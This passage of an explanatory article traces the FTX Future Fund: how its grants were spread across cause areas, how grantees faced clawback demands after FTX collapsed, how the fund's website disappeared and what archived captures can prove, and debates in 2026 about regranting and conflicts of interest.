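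The fund did not publish regrantors' names, so applicants could approach one directly only if they knew one. When a reader asked for a list, Jeff Kaufman replied that publishing one would overwhelm regrantors with requests, and Ryan Carey added that people could game a public system. Another commenter, Gavin, agreed that publicity would be worse but thought secrecy risked nepotism. The open call had offset that risk by letting anyone apply. By June the call was over and the fund had also discontinued its public forms for recommending grants and expressing interest, so people seeking money now depended on personal contacts.

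### Where the money went

The June update is the best record of how the fund's stated priorities translated into spending. By then, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, through regrantors, the open call and its own staff. Amounts in the table below are in millions of dollars. The fund rounded its totals, so the averages for the smallest areas are rough.

| Area | Awards | Total | Average | Regrants | Open call | Staff-led |
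|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism | 61 | 34 | 0.56 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Artificial Intelligence | 76 | 20 | 0.26 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Empowering Exceptional People | 18 | 10 | 0.56 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epistemic Institutions | 21 | 8 | 0.38 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic Growth | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 5 | under 1 | 2 |
| Values and Reflective Processes | 13 | 3 | 0.23 | 1 | under 1 | 2 |
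| Great Power Relations | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | under 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Research That Can Help Us Improve | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 |
| Space Governance | 7 | under 1 | under 0.14 | under 1 | under 1 | 0 |
| Other | 17 | 16 | 0.94 | under 1 | 1 | 15 |
| **All** | **262** | **132** | **0.50** | **31** | **27** | **73** |

AI received 29 per cent of the awards, more than any other area, but only 15 per cent of the money. The average AI award was about $0.26 million, compared with $1 million for biorisk. Much of this gap probably arose because vaccine trials cost far more than one person's time, which many of the AI awards paid for. Andi Peng, for example, received $42,600 for salary and computing, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 supported students, mostly in AI safety. Without the $10 million investment in HelixNano, the average for biorisk would fall to about $0.7 million.

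The three funding methods also produced very different mixes of grants. Regrantors put about 35 per cent of their money into AI. The fund's own staff, despite their worries about AI, made a single AI grant of $5 million, about 7 per cent of the money they gave. A few large grants made up much of the staff's total, so the AI share could easily have been different. Some of their other grants may have helped AI safety indirectly, such as the $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

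Effective altruism received the most money of any area, $34 million, of which $24 million came through staff-led grants. The team asked for less "meta" work, so applicants would have drawn a different lesson from its spending than from its request.

Longterm Wiki's summary of the launch post by Beckstead and colleagues describes AI safety and reducing existential risk as the fund's core priorities. This fairly describes what the team worried about most, but AI and biorisk together had received only 38 per cent of the money by mid-June. After FTX collapsed, Fortune (2022) named notable recipients, starting with HelixNano and Our World in Data, neither of which was an AI safety organisation. The fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems.

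The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune. Even if all of the additional $28 million had gone to AI, the area's share of the total would have been only about 30 per cent.

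## What happened to the page and its promises after FTX collapsed?

In early November 2022 FTX ran out of money to return its customers' deposits. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The journalist Teddy Schleifer posted the team's open letter to Twitter, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

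The founding team of four, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, signed the letter with a fifth colleague, Avital Balwit. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had paid for the fund. They thought the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. They no longer worked there, but they gave an email address and offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity.

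The letter did not give the number or value of the unpaid grants. By September, the fund had committed about $160 million to more than 110 non-profits, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Lokmat Times' *FTX seeks to recover donations made by exchange and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). Some grantees were still waiting for their money when FTX failed. The fund's June totals for each area show what it had promised, so grantees may have received much less. The fund also did not pay the prizes for changing its team's mind about AI.

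### Demands for the money back

By January 2023, FTX's new managers wanted to recover donations that grantees had already received. They were collecting the bankrupt company's remaining assets to repay customers and other creditors.

American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate sue to recover some of the payments the company made in the two years before it failed, which is called a clawback. Broadly, a payment is at risk if the company made it to cheat its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. Grants are at risk on the second ground because a donor gets nothing back that it could sell. A charity can be liable even if it didn't know about the fraud and has already spent the money on the promised work.

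The estate's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by the whole FTX group, which included the Future Fund. It pursued the largest first and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost. By the time a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing any of them, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. The firm's cutoff was unclear, since many people with grants under $50,000 had also received demand letters.

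Probably more than a third of that $70 million came from Effective Ventures, which was the legal parent of several effective altruist projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the Future Fund's largest grantees. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its British and American charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, held its own inquiry and was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets.

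Other recipients settled on different terms. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all its FTX money. GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Ventures Fund, and had passed it on to the charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. In May 2024, GiveWell paid $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds so that the estate would not pursue the charities that had received the grants. The estate had also asked the court in October 2023 for a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

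The FTX estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure, another of the fund's grantees. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that the organization had received about $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Before the lawsuit, he offered the estate roughly $700,000, a large part of what Lightcone had left, but the estate rejected the offer without proposing another figure. The estate also claimed a $1 million deposit that FTX had covered for a property purchase. Habryka said the title company still held the deposit and that it had never belonged to Lightcone.

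Critics asked why Lightcone had not given the money back. Habryka replied that almost nothing had been left to give, and that he had tried to raise money for FTX's creditors from Lightcone's two biggest funders. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute. He also admitted that he had ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023 on the advice of every lawyer he interviewed, and had come to think this was a mistake.

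Habryka thought the law treated non-profits badly and noted that some judges had called for reform. A commenter saw less room for reform. FTX had made all its payments to Lightcone within about seven months, and if the law protected recent gifts, a failing company would have a reason to give money to charities before its creditors could claim it. The commenter also pointed out that the grants had paid for some charitable work, while FTX's victims had received nothing from them. Lightcone later settled. CinnasVerses, a hostile commenter on another site, quoted Lightcone as writing that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to fund the settlement.

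The two-year deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024, so most grantees could stop worrying about being sued. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, published two months later, a grantee was probably safe if the estate had not sued and the two sides had not agreed to extend the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend it. Grantees abroad were less certain. One in New Zealand, where the limit is six years, still saw a small risk of a claim but doubted that anyone would hire local lawyers over a modest grant.

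Some grantees felt they should give up the money anyway. One donated all of a small grant to GiveWell's recommended charities and to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite* is by a grantee who had about a fifth of a $33,000 grant left and thought that keeping stolen money would be indefensible, even though the legal deadline had passed. The estate did not respond to the grantee's offer to return the money, so the grantee planned to donate it to Feeding America, whose work was far removed from anything FTX had funded.

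The sums FTX collected from charities mattered a lot to them but were small for the estate. In July 2026, FTX announced a fifth payout of about $900 million to creditors (FTX, 2026), nearly 13 times what it had collected from non-profits by the time of the examiner's report.

### How the website disappeared

The fund's website stayed online for about a month after its staff left. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, captured the launch announcement by Beckstead and colleagues on 28 November 2022. The site's menu still linked to "Areas of Interest", "Project Ideas" and "Apply".

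The last working capture of the site was from 12 December. Four days later, an Effective Altruism Forum user found that every page returned an error. Public records showed that the domain registration would expire on 23 February 2023, but not who owned the domain. They also did not show which company hosted the site, because its traffic passed through Cloudflare, an intermediary between websites and their visitors.

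The same user found another copy of the site on a subdomain belonging to The Glasshouse Project, a web design company that had presumably built it. A commenter compared the grants pages and found that the designer's copy had last been updated in June 2022, whereas the fund had updated the live version in September and reported a higher total. The user concluded that old links should point to the Wayback Machine rather than to the designer's copy, and the EA Forum made that change in its article on the FTX Foundation.

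Another commenter downloaded nearly all of the designer's copy, warned that the download might have gaps, and published its checksum. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Anyone who later receives the download can use it to check that nobody has altered the file since December 2022. But the checksum cannot show that the designer's copy matched the live site, and the copy's grants page was about three months behind by then.

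The designer's copy of the areas page may not show the final wording, because the fund could have rewritten the page between June and December without the copy changing. A late Wayback Machine capture would be better evidence of the final wording, and an early capture would be better evidence of what applicants read in March.

The fund edited its pages after publishing them, so the text on a page could be newer than the date at the top. The launch announcement captured in November was still dated 28 February but included a note that the open call had closed on 21 March. The same note on the Effective Altruism Forum had slightly different wording about where the team would announce any future call. The team also rewrote a question on the application form after a reader found it unclear.

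### What the captures can prove

A capture is good evidence of what a page contained on a given day. Two captures can show that the page changed between them, but not exactly when or why.

On 31 August 2022 the fund's grants page listed $470,000 for Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities. A reader later noticed that the entry had gone and asked what had happened in a comment on the launch post (FTX Future Fund, 2022), where the website directed questions. The fund might have cancelled the grant, Charity Entrepreneurship might have turned it down, or someone might have listed it by mistake. The archived pages would look the same in each case, so a researcher would need a statement from one of the two organisations, or payment records, to find out which it was.

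The same reader also found a grant to Michael Robkin in the main list that disappeared when they filtered for either open-call or staff-led grants. Every entry was supposed to be one or the other. A capture of a filtered page could therefore omit a grant that the fund had announced elsewhere on the same day.

Interactive lists are also hard to archive, because the Wayback Machine may save what a page shows when it first loads and miss what appears after a click. After the site went down, another forum user found captures of the regrants page from 24 October and the grants page from 1 November, but thought the lists looked too short to be complete. Someone replied that they probably were complete and gave a total of $132,745,920. That is close to the fund's total in June and about $27 million less than it had awarded by September, so the person may have added up an old list.

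The page's text is easier to check than a database because other people copied it. The prize announcement quotes the page's introduction to AI, and a comment on the launch post quotes its passage on helping professionals change their work. The spending totals survive in the Future Fund's June update. All of these are on the Effective Altruism Forum, which did not depend on FTX's servers. The fund could have edited its own posts, but not someone else's comment. If a captured page matches one of these quotations, it is very unlikely that both are wrong.

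### Arguments about the fund in 2026

On 23 November 2026, Nathan Young posted *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* on LessWrong, asking what the fund and the people around it had got wrong, apart from the fraud itself. Young (2026) suspected that "freewheeling regranting" like that of 2022 might be coming back. In the first few hours, only one other person joined the discussion, Austin Chen of Manifund, which runs its own regranting programme. Their exchange is useful because both know this kind of funding well, but it represents the views of only two people.

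Chen respected the fund's reasons for keeping its regrantors' names private but doubted that the secrecy had worked. Manifund publishes the names of its regrantors. Young had heard that some groups of friends started performing for the regrantors among them, and that at least one regrantor had favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and name nobody. If they are true, secrecy kept strangers from lobbying regrantors but did little about people who already knew one, the kind of nepotism a reader had warned about in 2022. Young wanted stricter reporting of conflicts of interest and suggested prediction markets on whether a grantmaker would fail to declare one.

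Conflicts of interest among the fund's own staff were also a concern. After the collapse, Fortune pointed out that the fund had given substantial sums to groups with close ties to the people who ran it. Such grants would have been hard to avoid altogether in a movement this small, which is a reason to disclose the ties and have someone else decide.

Young thought it was a larger mistake that nobody had investigated the donors. In Young's view, Open Philanthropy should have set aside money to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, even if doing so was awkward.

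In a few weeks, an investigator could have collected the accounts that later appeared in comments on the resignation letter by Beckstead and colleagues. A former employee of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, described heavy losses and mismanaged assets there before a group of staff walked out in 2018, and had been told that people had raised the matter with leaders of effective altruism. Another commenter had asked some of those leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and heard only that the split had been hard. A third person, from Lightcone, had heard many private warnings that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, though nobody had expected large-scale fraud. These accounts would not have proved that FTX was misusing customers' money, but they might have persuaded some people to promote Bankman-Fried less or to avoid relying on his grants.

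The person from Lightcone had accepted the fund's money despite those warnings, arguing that taking money from a donor of doubtful character leaves better donors with more to spend on other projects. Lightcone also expected fewer restrictions from FTX. But it went to a different funder for a property loan, because a loan from FTX would have tied it to the company for much longer. Another commenter suggested that grantees with reservations publish them on the day they accept a grant, so that taking the money does not look like an endorsement.

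This disagreement matters for AI safety because much of the field's money comes from a few fortunes. When one of them disappears, many projects lose their funding at once, and the remaining donors cannot easily fund them all. Grantees may also be slow to criticise a donor they cannot replace. But for a few months the Future Fund gave people with unusual projects a second place to apply, and refusing Bankman-Fried's money would have made the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

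Effective Ventures responded to the collapse by turning its projects into separate legal entities. That protects each project from the others' debts, but they can all still depend on the same donors. Young wanted outsiders to scrutinise the funders and invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons, a current funding programme, for money. Young included Lightcone Commons among the funders to investigate, so any journalists it paid would be investigating their own funder.
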